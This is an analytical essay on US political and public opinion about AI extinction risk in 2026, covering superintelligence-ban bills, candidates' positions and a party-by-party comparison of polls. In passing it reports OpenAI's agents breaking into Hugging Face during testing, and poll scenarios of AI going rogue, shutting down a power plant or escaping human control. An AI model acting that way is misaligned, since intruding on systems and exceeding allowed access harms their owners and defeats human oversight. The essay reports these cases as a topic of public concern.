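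*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's first summary of their bill, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Chatbots already on sale arguably do that, which matters because the department's duties would include supervising the destruction of superintelligence. The version presented on 23 September is narrower. It requires a system to exceed human performance "across most domains" or be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. But a developer may not know whether a model meets either test until after training it, so the bill would restrain developers mainly through the pause.

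Several employees of AI companies backed Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence. One of them, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a similar ban, which defines superintelligence by its ability to disempower the state (Common Dreams, *'Don't Wait, Regulate'*).

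Ro Khanna, whose California district includes part of Silicon Valley, co-sponsored the ban but also proposed a plan that could outlast it. He wants a federal agency for AI like those that regulate nuclear power and aircraft, legal protection for whistleblowers, and criminal penalties for releasing a model without certification. Certification before release is suited to the risk that a model will help customers make weapons. It would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was still testing, so the agency would also need authority inside the laboratories.

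Other Democrats want less. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland demanded that OpenAI submit its models to federal safety reviews. Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked for a bipartisan select committee with the power to compel testimony. It could find out what the companies know but could not restrain them. Solender reports that the idea is widely popular among House Democrats, despite complaints from members who fear their own committees would lose jurisdiction. The anonymous skeptic also liked it, because the committee could "do that work for me".

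### The presidential hopefuls

Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, has moved the furthest toward regulating AI. In 2024 he vetoed a bill that would have required safety testing of the largest models, and a year later he signed a milder transparency law. The day after Coxon resigned, he announced that he had signed the first state law setting rules for independent auditors of AI. On 18 September he ordered officials to speed up two of the state's AI laws and to explore requiring a kill switch in the most advanced models. But he has not broken with the industry, and OpenAI announced its support for the auditing law at about the time he signed it.

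Pete Buttigieg, the former transportation secretary, gave one of the clearest statements of belief when he said on NBC that "of course" AI poses a threat to humanity. He called for a kill switch and for regulation like that of nuclear energy. JB Pritzker, the governor of Illinois, also spoke of a threat to humanity. In these remarks, neither man went as far as saying that everyone may die, and neither gave a probability.

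Two other possible candidates wrote plans mostly about other issues. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona proposed a trust fund to retrain workers whose jobs AI threatens. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, organized his plan around protecting the public, workers and children.

### Jobs, data centers and billionaires

Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez co-sponsored the ban on superintelligence, but she told her supporters that billionaires want people to believe robots will destroy humanity. She said "the biggest threat to humanity are the tech oligarchs themselves". These positions are consistent, because a ban would also deny the oligarchs a very powerful tool. Casar gives the two fears more equal weight, warning of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI".

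Gage uses the term "AI Populists" for people who think the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself. Teachers' unions and AI workers fund one of their political groups, and a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign helps lead another. They want to make donations from the AI industry an embarrassment and to make Democrats the party that stands up to it. They can pursue this without persuading voters that AI might cause extinction.

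In a New York congressional primary in June, a super PAC backed by the technology right spent heavily against Alex Bores, a champion of AI safety rules. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the state's AI safety law and also wanted to halt data center construction, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Voters who dislike a data center's noise or its effect on their electric bills could support Lasher without having any view about superintelligence. People who fear extinction from AI often welcome a halt to construction because it would slow AI companies down.

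Democrats still disagree about whether to stop advanced AI or license it, and whether executives who ask for rules are allies or a cartel. In November Yassamin Ansari, a congresswoman from Arizona, said that a pause and a ban on superintelligence "can't wait until 2027", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. On 25 November leading Democrats demanded new restrictions after further reports of safety alarms inside the companies (Mills, 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*). The party takes control of Congress in January but has not settled on a bill.

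## Whether conservative voters believe in the danger less

Politicians' statements are a poor guide to what voters believe. In the week when Trump called the danger a hoax, about six in ten of his own voters told pollsters there was at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Harris voters were more worried by about ten points, whereas in 2023 Trump voters were more worried by about the same margin. The reversal may be real, but the pollsters asked different questions in those two years, and the choice of question affects the answers more than party does.

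The pollsters sorted people by party or past vote, so the figures describe Republicans and Trump voters, not conservatives as such.

### When Republicans worried more

In April 2019 the pollster Scott Rasmussen asked American voters whether AI was a threat to the human race. He found that 57% called it at least somewhat of a threat, including 16% who thought it a very serious one, while only 10% saw no threat. Hot Air's *Poll*, an article on a conservative site, adds that Republicans were more worried than Democrats. This surprised the writer, because younger people were also more worried and Republicans tend to be older. The article gives no party figures, so the difference could have been small enough to be chance.

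Rasmussen's poll came more than three years before ChatGPT, when few respondents can have used a machine that could hold a conversation. Many people had tried one by the time Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 4,415 adults online from 9 to 15 May 2023, two weeks before the *Statement on AI Risk* came out. Daily Maverick (2023), which carried Reuters' story, reports that 61% agreed that AI poses risks to humanity, 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure. Of those who voted for Trump in 2020, 70% agreed, compared with 60% of Biden voters.

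Gizmodo put the Trump figure in its headline, *70% of Trump Voters Think AI Threatens Humanity, Poll Finds*, and The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity's future* gives the same two numbers. The gap is too large to be sampling error. Around 30% of American adults voted for Trump in 2020 and around 30% for Biden, so the sample probably included about 1,300 voters for each. The margin of error on the difference between two groups of that size is about 4 points.

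The Hill also reports that evangelical Christians in this poll were more worried than other Christians, even though someone who believes that God will decide when history ends might be expected to worry less about machines ending it.

The people who agreed may not all have had extinction in mind. The news reports paraphrase the question in several ways, from "AI poses risks to humanity" to "AI threatens humanity", and none of these mentions extinction. Someone who thinks AI will put millions out of work, or teach children to pray to a chatbot, could honestly say that it threatens humanity's future. Such fears are common on the populist and religious right, so they may explain some of the Republican lead.

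A poll two months later fits that explanation. In July 2023 YouGov asked 1,001 voters, on behalf of the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), whether AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. This time 78% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats said it could. With about 350 people in each party, the margin of error on that gap is about 6 points, so the parties were effectively level. The same survey found that 70% of voters agreed with the 2023 statement. AIPI is a campaign group and may have chosen wording that raised the totals, but it had no obvious reason to raise one party's more than the other's.

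YouGov has also repeated a blunter question of its own, asking how concerned people are that AI will bring about "the end of the human race". In April 2023, 19% of 20,810 adults were very concerned and another 27% were somewhat concerned. At least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people. That November, YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) found that 43% of 1,989 adults were very or somewhat concerned. By the end of 2024, the share had fallen to 36% of 1,110 adults, according to MarketingProfs. Concern rose again during 2025.

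These totals cover everyone, so they can't show which party moved. Belief in the danger fell by ten points in under two years, even though the question's wording didn't change. One plausible reason is that people got used to using chatbots for tasks like writing emails and didn't see them cause serious harm.

### The first polls after Trump's return

The University of Wisconsin surveyed 2,519 adults online from 7 to 16 October 2025. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 47.0% of Republicans, 48.7% of Democrats and 49.5% of independents chose one of the top two of five answers when asked how risky AI would be for society. The report calls AI "a relatively nonpartisan issue", which fits those numbers.

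But "risky for society" is even broader than "risks to humanity". A Democrat worried about biased hiring software and a Republican worried about woke chatbots would both call AI risky for society without thinking about extinction. The survey is good evidence that Democrats and Republicans were equally uneasy in late 2025, but hardly any evidence about whether they expected AI to kill people.

Respondents also said whether they agreed that generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT, "can only do what humans tell them to do", which is almost exactly Jay Obernolte's argument for staying calm. Nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, about 42% of the Americans surveyed agreed at least somewhat, 33% disagreed and the rest took neither side. Someone who agrees could still fear extinction, since a terrorist could tell an obedient machine to design a virus.

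Democrats first appear clearly more worried than Republicans in a March 2026 YouGov poll, in which 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. The question didn't mention AI, so respondents could have been thinking of hydrogen bombs or engineered viruses, and some Democrats may have been concerned because they distrusted Trump with the nuclear codes. If the poll included about 350 people from each party, the margin of error on the gap would be 7 points before allowing for weighting, so the 9-point gap is only just outside it.

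### One poll with two true headlines

Politico's poll by Public First, a London research firm, is the most useful for comparing the parties. The firm surveyed 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September 2026, just after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown. Trump dismissed the warnings on the first day of the survey and called them a hoax on the second. Respondents rated the risk that AI would destroy humanity, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down their answers by how they voted in 2024.

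| Risk that AI destroys humanity | All adults | Trump voters | Harris voters | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 17% | 17% | 0 |
| Significant | 20% | 17% | 26% | 9 |
| Moderate | 26% | 27% | 29% | 2 |
| At least moderate (sum) | 63% | 61% | 72% | 11 |

The Blaze, a conservative outlet, wrote that both sides "have the same fear". On the left, Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* also reported "little difference between Republicans and Democrats". Both are right if they mean people who think doom is almost certain. But the three rows added together show that Harris voters were 11 points more likely to see a serious danger. A Turkish newspaper's report, Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, gives 70% and 60%, a gap of ten points.

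Whether the 11 points could be chance depends on how many people were in each group. The Blaze asked Politico for more detail about the respondents but had no reply by its deadline, so the sizes have to be estimated. Trump and Harris each won the votes of a little under 30% of American adults in 2024, which suggests about 600 voters for each in the sample, though online panels may contain more voters than that. AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, included 368 Trump voters and 394 Harris voters. The same proportions would give Public First about 750 and 810, which is probably too many, because its sample also included people unlikely to vote. A fair guess is 700 in each group.

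With *n* people in each group, and shares *p* and *q* giving the answer, the 95% margin on the gap is

1.96 × √[(*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)) / *n*].

Putting in 0.61, 0.72 and 700 gives 0.049, or 4.9 points. With 600 people in each group, the result would be 5.3 points, so the guess about group size makes little difference.

Weighting matters more. AIPI states a margin of error of 4.2 points for its whole June sample, but a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 3.1. If weighting widened Public First's margin by the same proportion, the margin on the gap would be 6.7 points, and the true gap would probably lie between 4 and 18 points. A gap of 11 points could plausibly be chance only if each group had fewer than about 260 people, which is very unlikely in a survey of 2,064 adults.

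The tie at 17% is also inexact. The comparison has a margin of error of about 5 points, so Trump voters might be a few points more or less likely than Harris voters to think doom is almost certain. Careless respondents may also make the groups look more alike. People who click at random are equally likely to choose "almost certain" whichever candidate they voted for, and adding the same number of them to both groups narrows every gap between the groups. AIPI adjusts its figures for whether people passed attention checks, apparently to correct for this problem.

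Almost all of the 11-point gap comes from people who chose "significant", so the difference is one of degree, and part of it may come from how people use the word. The labels had no numbers attached, so one person could call a 5% chance of extinction moderate and another could call it significant. If Harris voters are quicker to use the stronger word, the two groups are closer in belief than they seem.

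Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary that "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day". Strictly, that figure is too low, because it leaves out people who consider the risk small but real, and they also think AI could destroy humanity. The 63% counts only people who consider the risk moderate or worse.

### Whether the gap has reversed

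In date order, the polls with party figures look like this:

| Date | Pollster | Subject of the question | Republicans or Trump voters | Democrats, or Biden or Harris voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Reuters/Ipsos | AI poses risks to humanity | 70% | 60% |
| July 2023 | YouGov for AIPI | AI could threaten the existence of the human race | 78% | 75% |
| October 2025 | Eom and colleagues | AI is highly risky for society | 47% | 49% |
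| March 2026 | YouGov | Concern that a technology will end the human race | 37% | 46% |
| September 2026 | Public First for Politico | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 61% | 72% |

A ten-point Republican lead in the top row becomes an 11-point Democratic lead in the bottom row. The margin of error on that 21-point swing is about 6 points, or perhaps 9 after weighting, so the swing more plausibly comes from the different questions than from chance.

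People who fear for jobs, faith or the family can agree that AI poses risks to humanity without believing it might destroy humanity. If such fears were more common among Trump voters in 2023, they would have agreed with the Reuters/Ipsos wording more often than the other side, even if both sides had the same view of extinction. With YouGov's July 2023 question, which is closer to Politico's, the swing is 14 points instead of 21.

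The questions also differed in form, with the 2023 poll asking people whether they agreed or disagreed with a statement and Politico's offering grades of risk. People tend to agree with statements in polls regardless of content, and survey researchers find this is more common among people with less education. Trump voters are less likely than Biden voters to have a degree, so the agree-or-disagree format could have slightly inflated their 2023 figure.

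Trump's voters also changed between 2020 and 2024. The two groups overlap, but the later one includes people who switched from the Democrats or had not voted before. If these newcomers were less worried about AI, the figure for Trump voters would fall even if nobody changed their mind.

The timing of the polls still gives some reason to think that opinion has really shifted. Republicans were ahead in the 2019 poll and both 2023 polls, and Democrats were ahead in all three later ones. Two of the six differences are small enough to be chance, and it is unknown whether Rasmussen's is, but differences in wording would be unlikely to split the earlier polls from the later ones so consistently.

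Democrats and Republicans have switched places on whether they trust AI to act in the public interest. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that it would, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*. By August 2026, the figures for the same question were 44% and 56%. The national figure hardly moved, ending at 46%, because the two shifts offset each other. The question isn't about extinction, but it shows that a steady national figure can hide large, opposite shifts within the parties. The national figures on the danger to humanity also look steady, at 61% in May 2023 and 63% in September 2026. In October 2026, 62% of voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future.

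Democrats have probably overtaken Republicans in worry by a modest margin, though the 21-point swing probably exaggerates the change. To measure it properly, a pollster would have to ask both parties the same question about extinction, in identical words, under Biden and again under Trump. YouGov's question about the end of the human race would suit this well. Still, most Trump voters in September 2026 saw at least a moderate risk, so disbelief does not seem to be the normal view on the right.

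### What people mean when they say AI could end humanity

Polls in 2026 found that between 27% and 73% of Americans believed in the danger, depending on the pollster and the question. In early June, 27% told The Argument, an online magazine, that human extinction from AI was likely. YouGov found in March that 41% were concerned about an unnamed technology, and 63% told Politico they saw at least a moderate risk. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released by Quinnipiac University Poll on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

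The summer's incidents may have raised the September figures, but they can't explain why the June figure is lower than the March one. "Likely" is a much harder test than "could potentially". The highest and lowest totals are 46 points apart, about four times the party gap in the Politico poll. A newspaper could make Republicans look very worried or calm by choosing which question to report.

The word "concerned" is ambiguous. A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that YouGov's question doesn't separate how likely people think extinction is from how bad they think it would be. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 400 registered voters and 120 AI experts to rate the likelihood and the impact of 18 possible harms separately.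 Both groups thought existential risks, such as the collapse of civilization, were much less likely than economic or ethical harms but much more damaging. Voters put the likelihood of existential risks higher than experts did.

A Republican and a Democrat might therefore agree on the odds and still answer YouGov differently because one of them worries more about everything. This is plausible, since Democrats also rated most of the issues in Gallup's survey before the midterms as more important than Republicans did.

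It is also unclear whether people fear AI itself or the humans using it. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll from mid-September, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. But harming people falls far short of ending humanity, and some of Quinnipiac's 73% must have been thinking of a dictator or a terrorist using AI. Hawley or Obernolte could share that fear without accepting anything Coxon said about machines escaping control.

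People who say that extinction is likely don't seem to act on it much, at least when they rank political issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes The Argument's survey of 3,008 registered voters, conducted from 29 May to 3 June. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two top issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction was likely did not name AI, and they made up 25% of all voters. Politico's figure is even stranger if taken literally, because it means that 17% of adults, or about 45 million people, think the destruction of humanity is almost certain, yet most of them presumably live as usual.

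Saying these voters don't care is too harsh, though, because a voter could expect extinction a century from now, or expect it soon but see no candidate who could prevent it. In early June, few candidates were offering to try. Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical to people until they see AI affecting their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. The attack on Hugging Face came about six weeks after the survey, but it did not affect most people's lives.

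Another explanation is that many respondents had never considered the question until a pollster asked it, and gave whatever answer came to mind. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and 24% had heard little or nothing about AI of any kind. Far more must have heard little about the risk of extinction.

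Most of the center's respondents had answered the same questions four months earlier, so it could check whether individuals gave the same answers twice. It used a correlation, which would be 1 if everyone kept the same place relative to everyone else and 0 if the first answer were no guide to the second. The correlation was 0.64 for whether AI would be good or bad for the country and only 0.56 for how much people had heard about AI, even though that question is about their own lives. Some of these changes were genuine, since people learn things in four months. But the national total on AI's effect on the country barely moved, so many people must have changed their answers in opposite directions.

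The center did not ask about extinction, but answers about it are probably at least as unsteady, since the subject is more remote than either of these. That is a good reason not to treat one person's "moderate risk" as a settled conviction, but a weaker reason to ignore the party gap. Random answers pull both parties toward the same figure, so any gap that remains reflects a difference between the groups, even if it is only a general mood about technology or the president.

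Democrats are somewhat more familiar with AI than Republicans, but that can't account for much of the gap. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 81% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. In YouGov's survey at the end of 2024, 49% of people who claimed to know a great deal about AI were worried about the end of the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents. Even if hearing about AI made people 20 points more likely to believe in the danger, which is a generous assumption, the nine-point difference between the parties would produce a gap in belief of only about 2 points.

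Views that rest on so little thought ought to be easy to change, and the Harvard event in March 2026 offers a small test. Kestin and Soares report that 9 of the 15 audience members who had previously heard only a little about the arguments gave a higher probability of catastrophe after about an hour of talk and discussion with Soares, and none gave a lower one. Of the 10 self-described experts, 8 gave the same answer as before and 2 gave a lower one. The groups are tiny, and nobody in them was a typical voter, but most people who answer a national poll are much more like the newcomers than the experts. A trusted politician who mocks the idea might be able to shift their views too, in the other direction.

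## Whether conservative voters want different things done

Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing*. By June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were mainly concerned, according to Pew's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI*, which includes people who lean toward each party. Only about one in ten in either party were mainly excited.

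People can be concerned about AI without wanting the government to act, so Pew's question about regulation is more useful here. In 2024, with Biden in office, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively. By February 2026 the figures were 61% and 74%, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Doubt that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly shifted the same way, from about six in ten people in each party in 2024 to 53% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats in 2026.

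Democrats don't seem to have lost faith in regulators in general. Tech Brew also reports that 54% of them trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, while 36% trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 54% trusted the United States and about a third trusted the European Union.

### Support for rules

Many people in both parties doubt the government's ability to regulate AI but still think it has done too little. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in the same weeks as Pew's survey. It found that 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In Pew's survey, 74% of Democrats doubted the government's ability to do so. If both surveys are accurate, at least 51% of Democrats hold both views, because 74% and 77% add up to 151%.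 The same calculation for Republicans gives at least 14%.

The 24-point gap in the Annenberg survey probably exaggerates how differently the parties feel about regulation itself, because a Democrat who says in 2026 that the government has done too little is also criticizing Trump. A Fox News poll in May asked registered voters what AI rules should put first, not how well the government had done. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose protecting the public interest over promoting innovation. The poll had 1,002 respondents, so the margin of error on that gap is about as large as the gap. But "the public interest" is easy to support. Reuters/Ipsos found a wider gap when it asked about stricter regulation, with 80% on the Democratic side and 61% on the Republican side in favor.

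Few Trump voters want no rules. In a May 2026 poll, 13% said the federal government should stay out and let the market decide, according to Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* (2026). About three in four wanted either strict regulation or broad principles for companies to work out. Those two options are far apart, and the second fairly describes the voluntary accord that Trump signed in September, so some Trump voters who want rules may already have the ones they want.

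Two groups that favor stricter rules have published even larger majorities. One is the AI Policy Institute, which sponsored the 2023 YouGov poll and says it wants public oversight to reduce "the catastrophic risks posed by superintelligence". *New Polling* (2026) reports the institute's surveys of 2,830 likely voters in ten toss-up House districts and 3,969 in eight states with competitive Senate races. In each survey 81% preferred regulatory guardrails, while 8% in the districts and 6% in the states wanted no regulation. The institute says the support crosses party lines, which is believable because the alternative was no regulation and "guardrails", a word Trump has used himself, doesn't commit anyone to a particular policy.

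The Institute for Family Studies is a more interesting sponsor because its allies are on the right. It had already campaigned against preemption, meaning a federal law or order that stops states from making or enforcing their own AI rules. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) describes the institute's survey of almost 6,200 people, which combined a national sample with larger samples in Michigan and five Republican states. Toscano and Stone say they tried to write neutral questions, and that several respondents accused them of favoring the AI industry.

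About 80% of respondents nationally wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harm to children, with strong support reported among both Trump and Harris voters. In the scenario closest to loss of control, in which an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant, 69% wanted major fines or penalties, compared with 70% for a chatbot that persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide. Support for penalties doesn't mean that respondents expect AI to go rogue, and the same is true of Hawley and his liability plan.

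Toscano and Stone also showed people statements by well-known figures without naming the speakers. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo's call for AI builders to "cultivate moral discernment," 44% with Hawley's claim that AI works against "the working man," and 35% with Sacks's case for cutting red tape so that American companies win. Andreessen's statement had the least support, at 32%, and almost as many people disagreed with it.

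The paper concludes that Americans are skeptical of building AI as fast as possible, but the statements it compares aren't equally easy to accept. It is hard to disagree with moral discernment, while Andreessen's passage calls AI quite possibly the best thing civilization has ever made. Sacks's statement is the better test because it describes a policy. Only 21% disagreed with it, a smaller share than agreed, and the largest group took no side.

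### Too fast, or fast enough

Republicans and Democrats differ more about the speed of AI development, though majorities of both say it is too fast. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said so in the AP-NORC poll of 24 to 28 September 2026.

About eight in ten adults in the poll also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Most people in each party agreed, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. A person who thinks control is secure can value it highly and still see no reason to slow down, as Vance did in his speech at Samford. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, told the Associated Press that AI would be overused and could make people lazy. But she said "the speed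 doesn't really bother me", because she expected any new technology to progress fast once it got going.

Less than four months earlier, the parties had been much closer. In a poll for the Economist from 29 May to 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, 2026). If that poll and AP-NORC's are comparable, the gap grew by 17 points over the summer, mostly because fewer Republicans said AI was moving too fast. That is probably more than sampling error. But it would be strange if the attack on Hugging Face had made Republicans less worried, so either something else changed their minds or the two pollsters reached different kinds of Republicans. The pollsters recruit people differently, which could explain some of the change.

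The September poll for Politico, taken the week before AP-NORC's, asked whether AI development should pause. As Cumhuriyet describes the wording, one option was that AI is already good enough, so development should pause to reduce the risks. The other was that development should continue because advanced AI could bring important benefits. The Blaze reports that 58% of Harris voters chose the pause and 28% wanted development to continue, compared with 44% and 40% of Trump voters. A pause was slightly more popular than continuing even among Trump voters, though the four-point difference could be chance.

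This poll also asked how likely AI is to destroy humanity, which allows a rough check on whether belief explains the disagreement over policy. Overall, 48% wanted a pause and 63% saw at least a moderate risk. Belief would explain the most if everyone who wanted a pause saw such a risk. In that case, 76% of the people who saw a risk would want a pause (48 divided by 63), and nobody else would. Harris voters were 11 points more likely to see the risk, so they would be about 8 points more likely to want a pause (0.76 × 11). The actual gap was 14 points. This estimate doesn't account for how serious a risk people saw, and Harris voters were more likely to call it "significant". Still, it suggests that a good part of the gap comes from something other than belief in the danger.

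### What people would give up to be careful

Competition with China is the obvious issue on which conservative voters might want something different. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,040 Americans to choose between a "careful controlled approach" and moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first. In each party, 75% chose the careful approach, according to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*. But that option included keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so voters who were very worried about China had good reason to choose it.

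In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between developing AI carefully to manage the risks and advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose caution, including majorities in every group, though Republicans and conservatives were more willing than Democrats and liberals to advance rapidly. This wording is fairer to people who want to race, but respondents could choose caution without accepting that China might win.

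Politico's polls mentioned that caution could mean falling behind. In May, a small majority of Trump voters outside his most loyal following still chose safety even if China developed AI faster, but the loyalists were evenly divided. In September, the pollsters asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind in order to reduce the danger. Americans were split, and Trump voters were especially likely to care about keeping the lead (Goddard 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). So the large majorities for caution seem to depend partly on pollsters not mentioning the risk of falling behind, which Johnson and Sacks stress.

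Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults in which 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. Republicans were less likely than Democrats to think China was already ahead (30% compared with 43%), so that belief doesn't seem to explain why they care more about the lead.

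In Fox's May poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. This is a problem for conservatives who want a treaty, such as Geoffrey Miller, because most of the Republicans he hopes to persuade start out opposed to working with other governments on AI. Some might still make an exception for a treaty against superintelligence.

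Slightly less than half of the adults in the AP-NORC poll called competing with China highly important for the government's AI policy, while about eight in ten said the same of human control and of protecting workers. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to stress China and economic growth, and less likely to stress the environment. People could rate every goal as important, though, so the answers don't show which goal they would give up for another.

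### Companies and parties

The annual Axios Harris Poll 100 scores the reputations of the most visible companies in America. In 2024 OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By 2026 the gap was 12 points, according to Axios, and it had also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. These are points on a reputation scale, so they can't be compared directly with percentages in other polls.

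Anthropic was an exception. The company had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, but its scores among Republicans and Democrats were only one point apart. It ranked 15th overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th. Either Republican voters didn't follow the White House in this quarrel, or most of them hadn't heard about it.

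Many ordinary Republicans have also come to view AI itself more favorably. Axios reports that 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had improved in the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. In April, 53% of Republicans viewed AI favorably and 61% of Democrats viewed it unfavorably, according to another Fox News poll reported in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026).

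The charge that the companies' warnings are just marketing has less support than its prominence might suggest. Cumhuriyet reports that in Politico's September poll, about half of respondents thought AI executives sincerely believed their warnings that the technology could destroy humanity, while 26% thought the warnings were a way to make products look more powerful or important. Cumhuriyet's article doesn't give the results by party.

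Polls disagree about which party voters trust more to handle AI:

- In April, Fox found Democrats ahead by 51% to 46%, which was within the margin of error.
- In mid-September, a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge, according to Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*.
- A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant Democratic advantage.
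- In AP-NORC's late September poll, 23% trusted Democrats more, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

The last result may explain the others. When a pollster makes people choose between the parties, those who trust neither still have to pick one, and small differences in wording or sampling can shift the result. The Washington Times (2026) reports a similar pattern in an NBC News poll from around the start of March, in which 33% thought both parties were handling AI badly and another 24% saw little difference between them. Even among people who belong to a party, only about half told AP-NORC that their own party was better on AI.

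The Annenberg survey asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said better. That 65-point gap is very large, but it was the smallest of the eight, and the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. People seem to answer questions that name Trump and Harris mostly according to which of them they like, and only slightly less so when the subject is AI.

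### The gaps side by side

The table orders the latest comparable figures by the size of the party gap.

| Answer | Pollster and date | Republicans or Trump voters | Democrats or Harris voters | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI rules should put the public interest before innovation | Fox News, May 2026 | 77% | 83% | 6 |
| Own opinion of AI has become more positive in the past year | Axios Harris, 2026 | 44% | 35% | 9 |
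| Doubts that companies will use AI responsibly | Pew, February 2026 | 53% | 65% | 12 |
| Doubts that the government can regulate AI effectively | Pew, February 2026 | 61% | 74% | 13 |
| Development should pause | Public First for Politico, September 2026 | 44% | 58% | 14 |
| Worried about losing a job or hours to AI (employed people) | Annenberg, February–March 2026 | 32% | 50% | 18 |
| The United States should coordinate with other countries | Fox News, May 2026 | about 40% | about 60% | about 20 |
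| It is highly important that the United States leads in AI | Pew, June 2026 | 54% | 34% | 20 |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 54% | 76% | 22 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg, February–March 2026 | 53% | 77% | 24 |

Human control is missing because the Associated Press did not publish party figures for it. It would probably come near the top, since the agency reported that the parties agreed on it but differed over China, the economy and the environment.

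Gaps that differ by only a few points could easily switch order in another poll, so only the difference between the top and bottom of the table means much. The parties are closest on an aim people can endorse without giving anything up. They are further apart when the question mentions a foreign rival or involves judging the Trump administration. Worry about jobs doesn't fit this pattern. Pace might not either, because YouGov's gap of five points would move it to the top of the table.

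The parties can also be on the same side of a question despite a large gap between them. Most Republicans and most Democrats say that AI is developing too fast, that the government has done too little, and that they doubt its ability to regulate AI. Coordinating with other countries is the only issue on which a clear majority of one party is in favor and a clear majority of the other is against.

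### Divisions among Trump's voters

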